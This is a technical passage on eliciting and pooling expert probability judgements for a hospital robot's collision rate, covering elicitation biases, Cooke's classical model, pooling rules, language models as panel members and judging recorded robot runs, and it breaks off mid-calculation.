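Asking experts for the "most likely" value instead of the median is a common mistake. Kantor (2019), in *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation*, gives the example of an expert who says that a quantity is most likely 40, at least 20 and at most 80. If the analyst fits a triangular distribution to these values, the true value is twice as likely to lie above 40 as below it. (Kantor says three times, but the triangle's area above 40 is twice its area below.) Estimates of rare accidents nearly always have this long upper tail, so treating the most likely value as the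 median understates the risk.

### What to leave out of the briefing

The experts should all get the same information: floor plans, hourly counts of people, an explanation of how the robot detects and brakes, and the results of any staged runs. A few practice questions also help. Kantor suggests asking how many street intersections a nearby city has. Walls and colleagues tell engineers that a probability describes what they know and does not test their competence. They also speak of "concerns" instead of "faults", because the word "faults" invites blame.

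The pack should not contain the robot's clean record over 400 crossings or its 10 contacts in simulation. The assessors will count those results later, so if an expert has already lowered an estimate because of them, they will be counted twice. In the earlier example with a good robot and a bad one, 400 clean crossings raised an assessor's probability that the robot was good from 50% to 86%. Counting them again would raise it to 97% without any new evidence.

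The detector engineer will know the results anyway, and asking him to forget them is unlikely to work. Running fresh trials after the elicitation and updating on those would be cleaner. If there is no time for that, the assessors should at least record who knew which results.

### What biased answers look like

Falconer and colleagues report that when researchers asked experts for ranges with a 95% chance of containing the truth, as few as 65% of the ranges contained it. At that rate, an expert answering 20 questions would miss 7 times instead of once. Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow, but assessors can't detect this from a single answer, because an expert who knows the subject well also gives a narrow range. To detect it, assessors need to ask seed questions, whose answers they already know or will soon know.

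Anchoring is easier to spot. People who start from a higher number end up with a higher estimate, even if the starting number came from someone else. If a facilitator mentions the simulated rate of 50 contacts per 100,000 crossings, and four of the five middle values then fall between 40 and 60, the assessors have mostly got back the number they supplied. An expert can also anchor on a previous answer, so Walls and colleagues suggest a separate probability scale for each concern.

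Availability bias makes people overestimate the probability of events that come easily to mind. A nurse who saw a cleaning machine knock over a patient last week will probably rate such an accident as more likely than she would have a month ago. If her reason rests on one vivid incident, the facilitator can ask how many months she has worked around such machines and how often this has happened.

Shared training is the hardest source of correlated error to detect because it looks like agreement. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they learned from the same textbooks and the same few accidents, the average of five experts' estimates is only as accurate as that of 1.7 independent experts, and the average of fifty is only as accurate as that of just under two. Bedford and colleagues doubt that an analyst could estimate these correlations without knowing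 more about the subject than the experts do. In practice, the best protection is to choose people with different backgrounds and to read their reasons, since five experts who all rely on the same reason provide little more than one opinion.

### Numbers too small for experience

Bedford and colleagues list four conditions under which feedback improves people's judgement: plenty of practice on similar tasks, clear outcomes, feedback specific to the task, and admitting the need to learn. Weather forecasters get a clear outcome every day, whereas someone estimating the rate of robot accidents gets almost none. A porter who watched 4,000 crossings in a year would have a 67% chance of seeing no contact if the true rate were 1 in 10,000 crossings, and a 96% chance if it were 1 in 100,000. A year without contact therefore gives him very little reason to prefer one rate to the other.

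The design of the answer sheet can make small probabilities harder to record. Walls and colleagues often have engineers mark a point on a line to show a probability. This works for a concern with a 45% or 90% chance of becoming a fault, but on a line 20 centimetres long, 1 in 1,000 is a fifth of a millimetre from the end. Asking engineers for a count out of 100,000 avoids this problem.

Before giving their three values, the experts can privately break such a probability into stages, as the previous section advised. An expert might judge that somebody is in the robot's path on 1 crossing in 5, that the robot then fails to stop in time once in 100, and that the person fails to get out of the way once in 10. Together these give 20 contacts per 100,000 crossings, and the probability of each stage is large enough for somebody to have an informed opinion about it.

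However, experts must estimate the probability of each stage on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. The robot probably fails to stop mainly when someone appears suddenly from behind the blind corner, and that person has little time to react either. If people fail to get out of the way in half of the cases where the robot fails to stop, the answer rises from 20 to 100, from well within the claim to its limit. An expert who answered the third question correctly for ordinary encounters would then underestimate the risk of an accident by a factor of five.

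Combining ranges across stages also needs care. Suppose the expert's 95% value is three times the middle value at every stage. Multiplying the three upper values gives 27 times the product of the middle values, but that would require all three stages to turn out badly together. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the correct factor is about 6.7. If the expert is an optimist who errs the same way each time, the factor is closer to 27.

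A chain of stages also covers only one route to an accident. It leaves out, for example, a patient who walks into the side of a robot that had detected him. Experts can list such routes and estimate the share of contacts from each, but Falconer and colleagues warn that people tend to spread probability evenly over whatever categories they see. If drip stands were one of four listed causes, experts would give them about a quarter of the contacts. If the list split them into moving and stationary drip stands, the two together would get about two-fifths.

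### Private answers, discussion and agreement

*Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) names four prominent procedures for groups of experts: Delphi, which dates from the mid-twentieth century; the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF); IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate); and a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke. In all four, the experts first answer privately.

| Procedure | Discussion | Final answer | Usual format |
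|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Experts see one another's answers without names, over several rounds | Separate answers, revised after each round | Often quartiles, which divide the probability into four equal parts |
| SHELF | Open, led by a facilitator | One distribution that the group agrees on | Quartiles, thirds, or "roulette", in which experts stack chips into a bar chart |
| IDEA | Open, after the first answers | Separate revised answers, which the analyst combines | A lowest, a highest and a best estimate |
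| Cooke's procedure | Not needed for the estimates | Separate answers, which the analyst weights by performance on seed questions | 5%, 50% and 95% values |

The evidence for these choices is uneven. Having experts first answer privately has the best support, because experiments on anchoring give a direct reason to keep other people's numbers from an expert who has not yet answered. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) describes how SHELF also masks the first estimates, even though the group must later agree.

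The evidence for discussion among experts is more mixed. *Bowtie Analysis without Expert Acquisition for Safety Effect Assessments* (Ehlers, Ryeng and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier research in which training and particular group procedures reduced bias. But discussion can also introduce bias. Subordinates may keep quiet or say what their manager expects, so Walls and colleagues put engineers and their line managers in different groups. Delphi's anonymous feedback avoids this problem, but it probably makes it harder to discover that two people have read the question differently.

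In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used expert judgement to estimate the earthquake hazard at 69 reactor sites in the eastern United States, and the Electric Power Research Institute did the same for 56 of them. According to Kotra and colleagues, the two studies used essentially the same data but got significantly different results, which reviewers generally attributed to how each study had combined its experts' answers. This is a good reason to keep each expert's answer, even if the group also agrees on a common one, because a later analyst who wants to combine the answers differently cannot recover them from the combined result.

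Falconer and colleagues report that it helps to show experts a graph of the distribution their answers imply. Kantor warns that an expert may accept the graph just to get on to the next question.

### The five experts' answers

The hospital's assessors follow the order of the IDEA protocol, in which each expert answers privately, joins a discussion and then answers privately again. The table gives their hypothetical answers as contacts per 100,000 crossings.

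| Expert | First 50% value | Final 5% value | Final 50% value | Final 95% value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward nurse | 400 | 30 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Porter | 80 | 20 | 80 | 400 |
| Detector engineer (maker) | 20 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| Independent safety engineer | 60 | 10 | 70 | 500 |
| Pedestrian researcher | 150 | 20 | 120 | 700 |

The highest first estimate was 20 times the lowest, and the highest final estimate was less than 7 times the lowest. Some of this narrowing is real progress. The nurse halved her figure when she realised she had been counting patients who touch a stationary robot, which the question excludes. The detector engineer raised his figure after the porter explained that a bed coming round the blind corner can hide the person pushing it. The researcher gave no new reason for moving from 150 to 120 and may just have been conforming. The assessors can tell progress from conformity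 only because they recorded the experts' reasons along with the numbers.

Three of the five middle values are inside the maker's claim. Only the detector engineer is at least 95% sure the claim is true, since he gives a 5% chance to a count above 90. The nurse thinks the count is as likely as not to exceed 200. At least one of them must be badly wrong. The engineer knows the detector better than anybody, but he also has the narrowest range and the clearest interest in a low number. The table doesn't show which of these explains his answer, and averaging it with the nurse's would only hide their disagreement. Seed questions are one way to find out.

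### Reactors and aircraft electronics

The best-known precedent for obtaining probabilities from experts is NUREG-1150, in which the NRC assessed the risk of severe accidents at five American nuclear power plants. Its analysts used expert panels where there was little or no operating data, and according to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, they concentrated on the issues they expected to contribute most to the risk. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks* records that one panel considered six issues about events inside the reactor vessel, including whether heat would break a main coolant pipe before the vessel gave way. This is a precise physical question about a single stage of an accident, and much narrower than whether the plant is safe.

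Hora and Iman (1989) list the method's principles, which include choosing experts with diverse opinions and training to reduce bias. After reviewers criticised the first draft of the study, the NRC made the procedure stricter and divided it into nine steps. The analysts fed the experts' answers into their models of the plants, which let them give a full account of the uncertainty in the results. The NRC's earlier study, from 1975, had no such account.

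Experts in NUREG-1150 could remain anonymous. For a later study with the European Commission, the NRC expected its 16 experts to let their names be linked to their answers if, for example, an independent review required it. The later rule seems better for validating the robot, because a reviewer needs to be able to find out if the lowest estimate came from the maker's own engineer.

Severe reactor accidents are so rare that nobody can check most of the expert panels' estimates in NUREG-1150 against real outcomes. The report is therefore more useful as a guide to questioning experts than as evidence of how accurate their answers are.

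*Building prior distributions to support Bayesian reliability growth modelling using expert judgement* (Walls and Quigley, 2001) addresses a problem with much faster feedback. In reliability growth testing, engineers run a new product until it fails, correct the fault and continue. In related work with British aerospace companies, Walls and Quigley's group asked engineers to name their concerns about a design and estimate the probability that each would become a fault in use. The group used the answers to build a prior for the number of faults in the design.

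The engineers could say little about how quickly a test would expose those faults, so Quigley and Walls, in *Confidence Intervals for Reliability Growth Models with Small Sample Sizes*, estimate the speed from the test itself. If the engineers expect $\lambda$ faults, and each appears at a constant rate $\mu$ per hour of testing, the expected number still hidden after $t$ hours is

$$\lambda e^{-\mu t}.$$

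In their example, which uses synthetic data based on a real test, a complex electronic system showed four faults in 1,500 hours. The project manager was satisfied with the best estimate of the chance of finding another fault in the next 1,000 hours, but not with its lower bound, and this supported a decision to test the system under greater stress.

This division of labour is sensible, but it relies heavily on $\lambda$. Suppose the engineers expect five faults, and a test finds four, on average halfway through. The model then estimates that 1.7 faults remain. If the test instead finds ten, twice as many as the engineers expected, the estimate falls to 0.9. Because the formula fixes the expected number at five, the extra failures can only raise the estimated rate at which the test exposes faults. Most people would conclude that the engineers had underestimated the number of faults.

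Bedford and colleagues suggest questioning the same experts again as results come in, which lets the analysts check the model as well as the experts. The hospital's assessors should do this if staged runs reveal a kind of failure that none of the five experts mentioned, because the final estimates in the table would be based on an incomplete list of ways the robot could hit somebody.

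## Scoring experts and combining their answers

Nobody can check the five experts' answers before the robot goes into service, so the assessors score the experts on seed questions instead. Cooke's method, usually called the classical model, is the best-known way to turn their scores into weights.

### From seed questions to a weight

For each seed question, the expert gives a 5%, 50% and 95% value, as for the real question. These values divide the possible answers into four bins: below the 5% value, between the 5% and 50% values, between the 50% and 95% values, and above the 95% value. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into the bins with probabilities $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$.

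After $N$ questions, the analyst works out the share $s_k$ of true answers in each bin and measures how far the shares are from the probabilities. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, uses the relative information,

$$I(s,p) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k},$$

where an empty bin contributes zero. It is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge. For a well-calibrated expert and many independent questions, $2N\,I(s,p)$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the tail probability of that distribution,

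$$C = P\big(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\,I(s,p)\big),$$

or the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

Suppose the hospital's assessors ask ten seed questions. For the independent safety engineer, the true answers fall into the four bins 1, 4, 5 and 0 times:

$$2N\,I = 20\,(0.1\ln 2 + 0.4\ln 0.889 + 0.5\ln 1.111) \approx 1.50, \qquad C \approx 0.68.$$

The detector engineer's counts are 3, 2, 1 and 4, so seven of the ten true answers lie outside his ranges. A well-calibrated expert would expect about one. His statistic is 21.1 and his score is about 0.0001.

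Calibration alone would reward people who give uselessly wide ranges, so there is also an information score, which rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. If $r_k$ is the fraction of this interval that the expert's bin $k$ occupies, the score for the question is

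$$\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k},$$

and the analyst averages it over the questions. Say a question asks how many centimetres from a drip stand the robot will stop, and the extended interval runs from 0 to 100. The safety engineer's values of 10, 40 and 70 score 0.24. The detector engineer's values of 35, 40 and 45 score 1.76.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off $\alpha$. The analyst normally tries different cut-offs, scores each resulting combined distribution on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off that gives the best score. Cooke proves that, with the cut-off, experts maximise their expected score in the long run only by stating what they really believe, but this long-run result guarantees little when there are only ten questions.

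The table gives hypothetical results for the panel, with no cut-off.

| Expert | True answers in the four bins | Calibration score | Average information score | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward nurse | 2, 5, 3, 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 18% |
| Porter | 1, 3, 3, 3 | 0.06 | 0.8 | 7% |
| Detector engineer (maker) | 3, 2, 1, 4 | 0.0001 | 1.8 | 0.03% |
| Independent safety engineer | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 49% |
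| Pedestrian researcher | 0, 4, 4, 2 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 26% |

The detector engineer's narrow ranges can't make up for his poor calibration. Halving all of them would add only about 0.6 to his information score, so he would have to halve them more than 5,000 times to match the safety engineer's weight, even if his calibration got no worse. Cooke chose the scores with this effect in mind. Calibration varies by orders of magnitude, while information changes slowly and mostly separates experts whose calibration is similar.

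This panel is better than most. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, rescored 453 experts from 45 published studies and found that 75% had a calibration score below 0.05. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate. An assessor who skips the seed questions should therefore assume that some of the panel's experts gave badly wrong ranges, but won't know which experts.

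### Where a robot's seed questions can come from

In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) rank seed questions by whether they concern the same subject as the real question and whether they ask for a prediction or a past result. Predictions on the same subject are best. Past results on the same subject and predictions on a neighbouring one are acceptable, and past results on a neighbouring subject are a last resort.

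For a robot, the best source of questions for scoring experts is a test campaign that hasn't happened yet. The assessors could schedule 200 staged encounters between the robot and drip stands for the week after the elicitation, and ask the experts how often the robot will stop less than half a metre away. If the tests are already over, an independent test house can keep the results sealed until everyone has answered. Records of earlier software versions are cheaper, but the detector engineer has probably seen them. Similar robots in other hospitals provide related questions, such as how many emergency stops per 10,000 crossings another maker's robot recorded last year.

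The robot's 400 real crossings are a bad source of questions for scoring the experts. The assessors will use the crossings later to update the panel's answer, so scoring the experts on them would use the same data twice. The number of contacts is also too small to make a good question. Hanea and Nane describe the same difficulty with a question about how many of ten healthy coral reefs will become diseased. An expert whose median is one can only give zero as the 5th percentile, which formally assigns a 5% chance to a negative number of reefs.

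The method assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the real one. Hanea and Nane see no reason to think that skill carries over to a different type of task. They cite a couple of studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how those quantities depended on each other.

This is a serious problem for rare accidents, because seed questions need known answers, and the events with known answers are mostly common. The safety engineer may predict stopping distances very well but have no idea how often a confused patient will grab a moving robot. Falconer and colleagues raise a related objection to another technique, in which analysts use an expert's past errors to correct new estimates. They object that this is impossible without past outcomes. A partial remedy is to include seed questions about rare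 events drawn from large records, such as injuries per million bed transfers across a region's hospitals. These would at least test whether an expert can estimate small rates.

### Performance weights against equal weights

Giving every expert the same weight requires no seed questions, so performance weights are worth the extra work only if they produce better answers. Early comparisons favoured performance weights, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that those comparisons judged each combination by the classical model's own score, on the same seed questions that had set the weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when tested this way, which is about what one would expect when the same questions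 are used to set the weights and to test them.

A fair test of performance weights needs questions that were not used to set them. The questions put to experts in a real study can rarely be used, because nobody can observe the answers, so researchers set the weights on some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. Robert Clemen ran the first such test in 2008, leaving out one question at a time. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later used the same approach on more studies in two analyses. One favoured performance weights and the other found no significant difference.

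Cooke replies that leaving out one question biases the test against performance weights, and his example is convincing. One expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, the other says 20%, and half the tosses land heads. The two experts deserve equal weight, and together they give each side 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one. The combination then gives tails only a 32% chance, although the toss it has to predict is a tail. Over ten tosses, this makes the combination look about a hundred times worse than it is.

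To avoid testing weights on the same questions used to set them, Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result like that would occur about once in 1,000 times. On average, the combined score from performance weights was 1.4 times that from equal weights, compared with 3.4 times when the same questions were used to set and test the weights. When 40 earlier studies were added and the results were averaged over all ways of splitting the questions, performance weights scored higher in 54 of the 73 studies.

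The combined score hides a difference in calibration that matters a great deal for safety. On new questions, the calibration score of performance weights was only about 75% of that of equal weights. Performance weights still had the higher combined score because their distributions were about twice as informative. Colson and Cooke consider the calibration gap small, and it is small compared with the gaps between individual experts. But narrower ranges are much less useful to a hospital than to, say, a ministry planning a budget, because the hospital's worst mistake is to put the upper limit on contacts too low.

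The size of the benefit also depends on whether the panel includes a well-calibrated expert. Performance weights beat equal weights by an average factor of 1.54 when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, but by a factor of only 1.14 when it was below.

Cooke reports errors or unexplained discrepancies in the programs that several critics used, and some of these are hard to dismiss. For example, he could not match 6 of the 28 studies in Lin and Cheng's first analysis to studies in the shared database. But he invented the method he is defending and checked the critics' results against his own software, so independent replication would still be valuable. Calleo's simulations provide some independent evidence. With eight simulated experts and 20 seed questions, performance weights without a cut-off reduced the error on new questions by 13% to 19% relative to equal weights. With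 the best-scoring cut-off, they did little or no better than equal weights, mostly because nearly all the weight went to one or two experts.

That result is why the hospital example leaves out the cut-off. The choice is debatable, because the weights that did well in Colson and Cooke's real studies used one.

### How much ten questions can settle

With ten questions, nobody can get a perfect calibration score, because that would require half a true answer to fall below the 5% value. The maximum is 0.83, for counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the four bins. Hanea and Nane give an example in which two experts have identical ranges, but one gets four middle values exactly right. An exact hit counts towards the lower of the two middle bins, so that expert's counts become 1, 6, 2 and 1, and the score falls to 0.39. They conclude that assessors shouldn't read much into differences between scores above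 about 0.05. However, the weights are proportional to the scores, so such a difference can halve an expert's influence.

A single question can also change an expert's weight considerably. The true answer was above the porter's 95% value on three questions. If one of those three answers had been just below it, his calibration score would have been 0.31 instead of 0.06 and his weight 28% instead of 7%. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane argue for at least 15, but they say that this number comes from experience and that nobody has properly studied how many questions experts can answer before they tire.

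Adding questions helps less if the answers share a cause. Suppose the assessors take all ten questions from one test week in which a newly polished floor makes the robot stop late. Every expert who did not know about the floor is wrong in the same direction on every question, and the score counts one surprise ten times. In three published studies that asked about the same kinds of quantity across regions and periods, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. His simplest correction replaces $N$ in the formula with the equivalent number of independent questions.

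Cooke instead thinks a decision-maker is entitled to demand independence. In his view, experts who would change their ranges after seeing the first few answers are not good enough. That seems harsh on someone whose only mistake was to miss one unusual week. The detector engineer gets almost no weight either way. If the ten questions count as only six independent ones, his score rises from 0.0001 to 0.005, but the safety engineer's rises to 0.83.

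### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Once the assessors have weights that add up to one, they still need a rule for pooling the distributions. A linear pool averages them, and a logarithmic pool multiplies them, with each weight as an exponent:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = \sum_e w_e f_e(x), \qquad f_{\text{log}}(x) \propto \prod_e f_e(x)^{w_e}.$$

The linear pool gives some probability to any value that at least one expert with nonzero weight considers possible. The logarithmic pool concentrates probability on values that all of these experts find plausible, and it gives zero probability to any value that one of them rules out.

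This example combines only the nurse's and the detector engineer's answers, with equal weights, and approximates each answer by a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The linear pool has a median of 62 contacts per 100,000 crossings and a 95th percentile of about 780. The logarithmic pool has a median of 51 and a 95th percentile of about 190. The nurse sees a 50% chance that the count will exceed 200. That chance is 25% in the linear pool but only 4% in the logarithmic pool, which nearly removes her warning.

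The one real advantage of logarithmic pooling is that the assessors get the same result whether they update each expert's distribution on new data and then pool, or pool first and then update once. With a linear pool, the two orders agree only if the assessors also adjust the weights according to how well each expert predicted the new data. That extra work is worth doing to keep the nurse's warning in the estimate.

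A common shortcut is to average the experts' values. For the hospital panel, this gives a median of 100 and a 95% value of 538, while an equally weighted linear pool has a 95% value of about 750. Colson and Cooke explain that averaging values concentrates probability even more than the logarithmic pool does. In 18 of their 33 studies, averaging values had a calibration score below 0.05. An assessor who receives a "panel average" should ask whether it averages the experts' values or their probabilities.

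Linear pools also show where experts disagree. Kantor pools the answers of six imaginary experts with equal weights and gets a curve with several peaks. Two peaks far apart are a good reason to go back to the experts and ask what each group knows.

### Five experts who learned from the same data

The previous section's example, in which five experts with correlated errors were worth only 1.7 independent ones, follows from a general formula. If each expert's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $n$ estimates has variance

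$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big),$$

so the $n$ experts are worth $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. Five engineers who trained on the same accident reports might have a correlation of 0.8, which would make them worth 1.2. They can cancel out one another's private mistakes but not the ones that came from the reports.

How much damage this does depends on the pooling rule. If five people all give the detector engineer's answer of 10, 30 and 90, a linear pool returns 10, 30 and 90. Someone who treated the answers as five independent measurements would multiply the five distributions, each with full weight, and the 95% value would fall from 90 to about 49 even though nobody had learned anything new about the robot. This is another reason to prefer the linear pool when assessors can't measure the dependence.

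Even a linear pool can give a shared opinion too much weight. If three of five equally weighted experts learned from the same reports, opinions based on those reports get 60% of the weight. The assessors could treat the three as one source, giving the group a third of the weight and each of the other two experts a third. Seed questions can help identify such groups, because people with the same background should get the same questions wrong in the same direction. But ten questions give only a rough indication, and a surprise like the polished floor would make the whole panel err in the same direction, regardless of background.

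### Language models on the panel

An assessor who is short of experts may consider using a language model. It can give 5%, 50% and 95% values as easily as a person can, so it can be scored on the same test. Its answers should be weighted by those scores, however fluent its explanations are.

Suppose a model gives such wide ranges that all ten true answers fall inside them, five above its middle values and five below. Its calibration score would be a respectable 0.55, but if its information score were only 0.05, it would get about 4% of the weight on the hospital panel. A model with ranges as narrow as the detector engineer's, and as many misses, would get almost no weight.

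Assessors need to choose seed questions more carefully for a model than for people. Any published result may have been in the model's training data, and a correct answer would then show memory instead of judgement. Assessors should therefore use unpublished results or tests that have not happened yet. As with human experts, and for the same reasons, the seed questions should have the same format and cover the same kind of quantity as the real question.

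Running the model many times doesn't create a panel of independent experts. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of 0.9, twenty runs are equivalent to 1.1 independent experts. Kantor repeats an old joke about asking 1,000 people to estimate the size of the emperor's nose. The average may look very precise even if none of them knows anything about the emperor. Different models may share much of their training data, so their errors could also be correlated. The same could happen to the human panel if several experts consult the same model before they answer. The facilitator should ask whether they did when recording their reasons.

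### The panel's pooled answer

The assessors combine the five final answers by spreading each expert's probability evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between that expert's three values and then averaging the five distributions.

| Linear pool | Median, contacts per 100,000 crossings | 95% value | Chance that the maker's claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 74 | 750 | 58% |
| Performance weights | 98 | 770 | 50% |

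The median of a linear pool must lie between the experts' lowest and highest medians, here 30 and 200. Performance weights raise it because they nearly exclude the detector engineer, who gave the lowest estimate. The 95% value hardly changes because it depends mostly on the experts who think a high rate is possible, and they all remain. The pooled answer is also less sensitive than the weights to a single seed answer. If one more of the porter's seed answers had fallen inside his range, his weight would have quadrupled, but the median would have moved only from 98 to 93.

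Using a logarithmic scale is also a choice. Hanea and Nane suggest it when answers to a question span more than four orders of magnitude, but the answers here span two. On a linear scale, the median would be about 126 and the 95% value about 810, so the choice of scale changes the median more than the porter's seed answer does.

With performance weights and the logarithmic scale, the panel's combined estimate has a median of about 1.0 contact per 1,000 crossings and a 95% value of about 7.7. On this estimate, which leaves out the 400 clean crossings and the simulated ones, the maker's claim is about as likely to be false as true.

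## Using experts to judge recorded robot behaviour

The panel estimated how often the hospital robot will touch somebody, but people also have to judge what happened in the tests already run. The 400 clean crossings were counted as clean because somebody watched them and saw no contact. For milder events, such as passing too close, a person's verdict may be the only measurement. These verdicts contain errors, and when failures are rare, even a small error rate can produce more false reports of failure than there are real failures.

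### Writing the rule and keeping judges blind

Like the panel, the judges need a more precise question than whether the robot was safe. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to testing learned robots, recommends writing detailed success criteria before the tests. It also recommends that someone other than the person who wrote the criteria apply them, because a second reader is more likely to notice what is ambiguous or missing.

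A loose rule for judging success usually makes a robot look better than it is. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Binary Success* that standard tests often report success rates above 95% for grasping an object. When they required robots to grasp the correct part of the object, the best one had a success rate of 80%. The two figures come from different tests, so the stricter rule may not explain the whole gap.

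For the hospital robot, the rule might be:

> While the robot was moving, did any part of it or its load come within 30 centimetres of a person who was not reaching towards it? Answer yes, no or cannot tell.

A "cannot tell" option is worth including because a judge who has to guess will probably say no. The assessors can later count the crossings marked "cannot tell" first as harmless and then as close passes, to see whether the difference matters.

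Several people should judge each recording without seeing one another's verdicts, the software version or the robot's own estimate of the gap. Robot researchers increasingly do this. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), evaluators answered yes-or-no questions about each run without knowing which model controlled the robot. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) describes a similar procedure that also gives operators breaks, since tired people judge less consistently.

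Blind judging does not help if somebody biases the test before the recording starts. *RoboChallenge* (2025) reports that one tester found where to place a box so that the robot was more likely to succeed, then kept placing it there. The assessors should therefore fix the starting positions in advance.

When judges disagree, another expert can review the recording, preferably from a second camera angle and without seeing the original verdicts. The assessors should keep those verdicts to estimate the judges' error rates. If many disputes are about the same question, such as whether a drip stand counts as part of a person, the assessors should correct the judging rule and have all the recordings judged again. If only the disputed recordings were rejudged, the dataset would mix verdicts made under two different rules.

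Some safety rules can be checked without expert judges. In *SAFE-SMART*, Sanano, An and colleagues (2025) translated safety rules into formulas that a program checks against recorded movements. One rule required a car in a video game to return to the track within 60 time steps of leaving it. The original model met this requirement in 8% of runs, and a retrained one in 99%. A game can record the car's exact position, whereas a hospital robot's log contains only what its sensors detected. If the robot fails to detect a patient, a program checking the log will treat the corridor as empty. To check the distance between robots and people, assessors therefore need an independent camera and probably someone to watch the footage.

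### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two porters judge the 400 crossings. Each flags 20 as too close, and 12 of these are the same. They agree on 384 crossings, or 96%, which sounds excellent. But most crossings are obviously harmless, so two people who each flagged 20 at random would also agree on about 90.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. To find $p_e$, the analyst multiplies the two judges' shares of "yes" verdicts, does the same for "no", and adds the results. Here

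$$p_e = 0.05^2 + 0.95^2 = 0.905, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.96 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.58.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The porters' kappa of 0.58 is moderate because both flagged only 12 of the 28 crossings that at least one of them flagged.

Agreement between experts also doesn't show that their grading rule is a good one. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers graded 908 successful runs as high, medium or low quality, with a kappa of 0.85. For one task, their rule allowed a medium grade even if the robot had collided once with a nearby object, which a hospital would want to know about.

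Analysts often measure the reliability of numerical ratings with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between recordings. In *BOT-Scale* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated each of 800 videos of robot arms. The average of the eight ratings had a reliability of 0.951, which implies about 0.71 for one rater and 0.88 for the average of three, so most of the benefit of adding raters comes from the first few.

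### Finding each judge's errors without known answers

Majority voting gives a careless judge as much influence as a careful one. The Dawid–Skene method, which two statisticians published in 1979, instead estimates how often each judge makes each kind of mistake, even though nobody knows the right answers. It works as follows:

1. Take the majority verdict on each recording as a provisional answer.
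2. Compare each judge with the provisional answers to estimate how many close passes that judge catches and how many harmless ones the judge wrongly flags.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each recording shows a close pass.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with these probabilities in place of the provisional answers, until the numbers stop changing.

If $\pi$ is the estimated share of close passes and $v_j$ is judge $j$'s verdict, step 3 uses

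$$P(\text{close} \mid v) = \frac{\pi \prod_j P(v_j \mid \text{close})}{\pi \prod_j P(v_j \mid \text{close}) + (1-\pi)\prod_j P(v_j \mid \text{harmless})}.$$

Suppose 20 of the 400 crossings were too close. The nurse and the pedestrian researcher each catch 90% of the close passes but also flag 20% of the harmless crossings. The safety engineer catches 95% of the close passes and flags 1% of the harmless crossings. On average, majority voting would report 36 close passes, nearly twice the true number. The first round of the method lowers this to about 31, and later rounds bring it down towards 20.

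The evidence is how often the experts agree. The engineer flags about 23 crossings, and the nurse and the researcher both flag 16 of these. Among the remaining 377, the nurse and the researcher flag 76 each but agree on only 16, which is about what chance would produce. If most of those flags marked real close passes, they would agree much more often. So when both flag a crossing and the engineer does not, the formula gives only a 5% probability that it was too close, even though they are the majority.

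The method requires at least three judges. With two, the verdicts give three independent frequencies, but there are five unknowns (the share of close passes and two error rates per judge). With three, there are seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns.

The method assumes that, given the true answer, judges make mistakes independently of one another. If a pillar hides the gap from the camera, all three judges may miss the same close pass, and their agreement will make them look more accurate than they are. The method also needs enough failures to estimate what share of them each judge catches. The assessors can protect against both problems by staging some crossings with a measured gap and mixing those recordings in with the others. They can then check each judge's answers against the measured gaps, as they would check forecasters' answers to seed questions.

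### Small errors and rare failures

Suppose a simulator or a fleet of robots produces 10,000 recorded runs, and 5 of them are real failures. The judges catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag only 0.1% of safe runs. On average, they report

$$5 \times 0.9 + 9{,}995 \times 0.001 \approx 14.5$$

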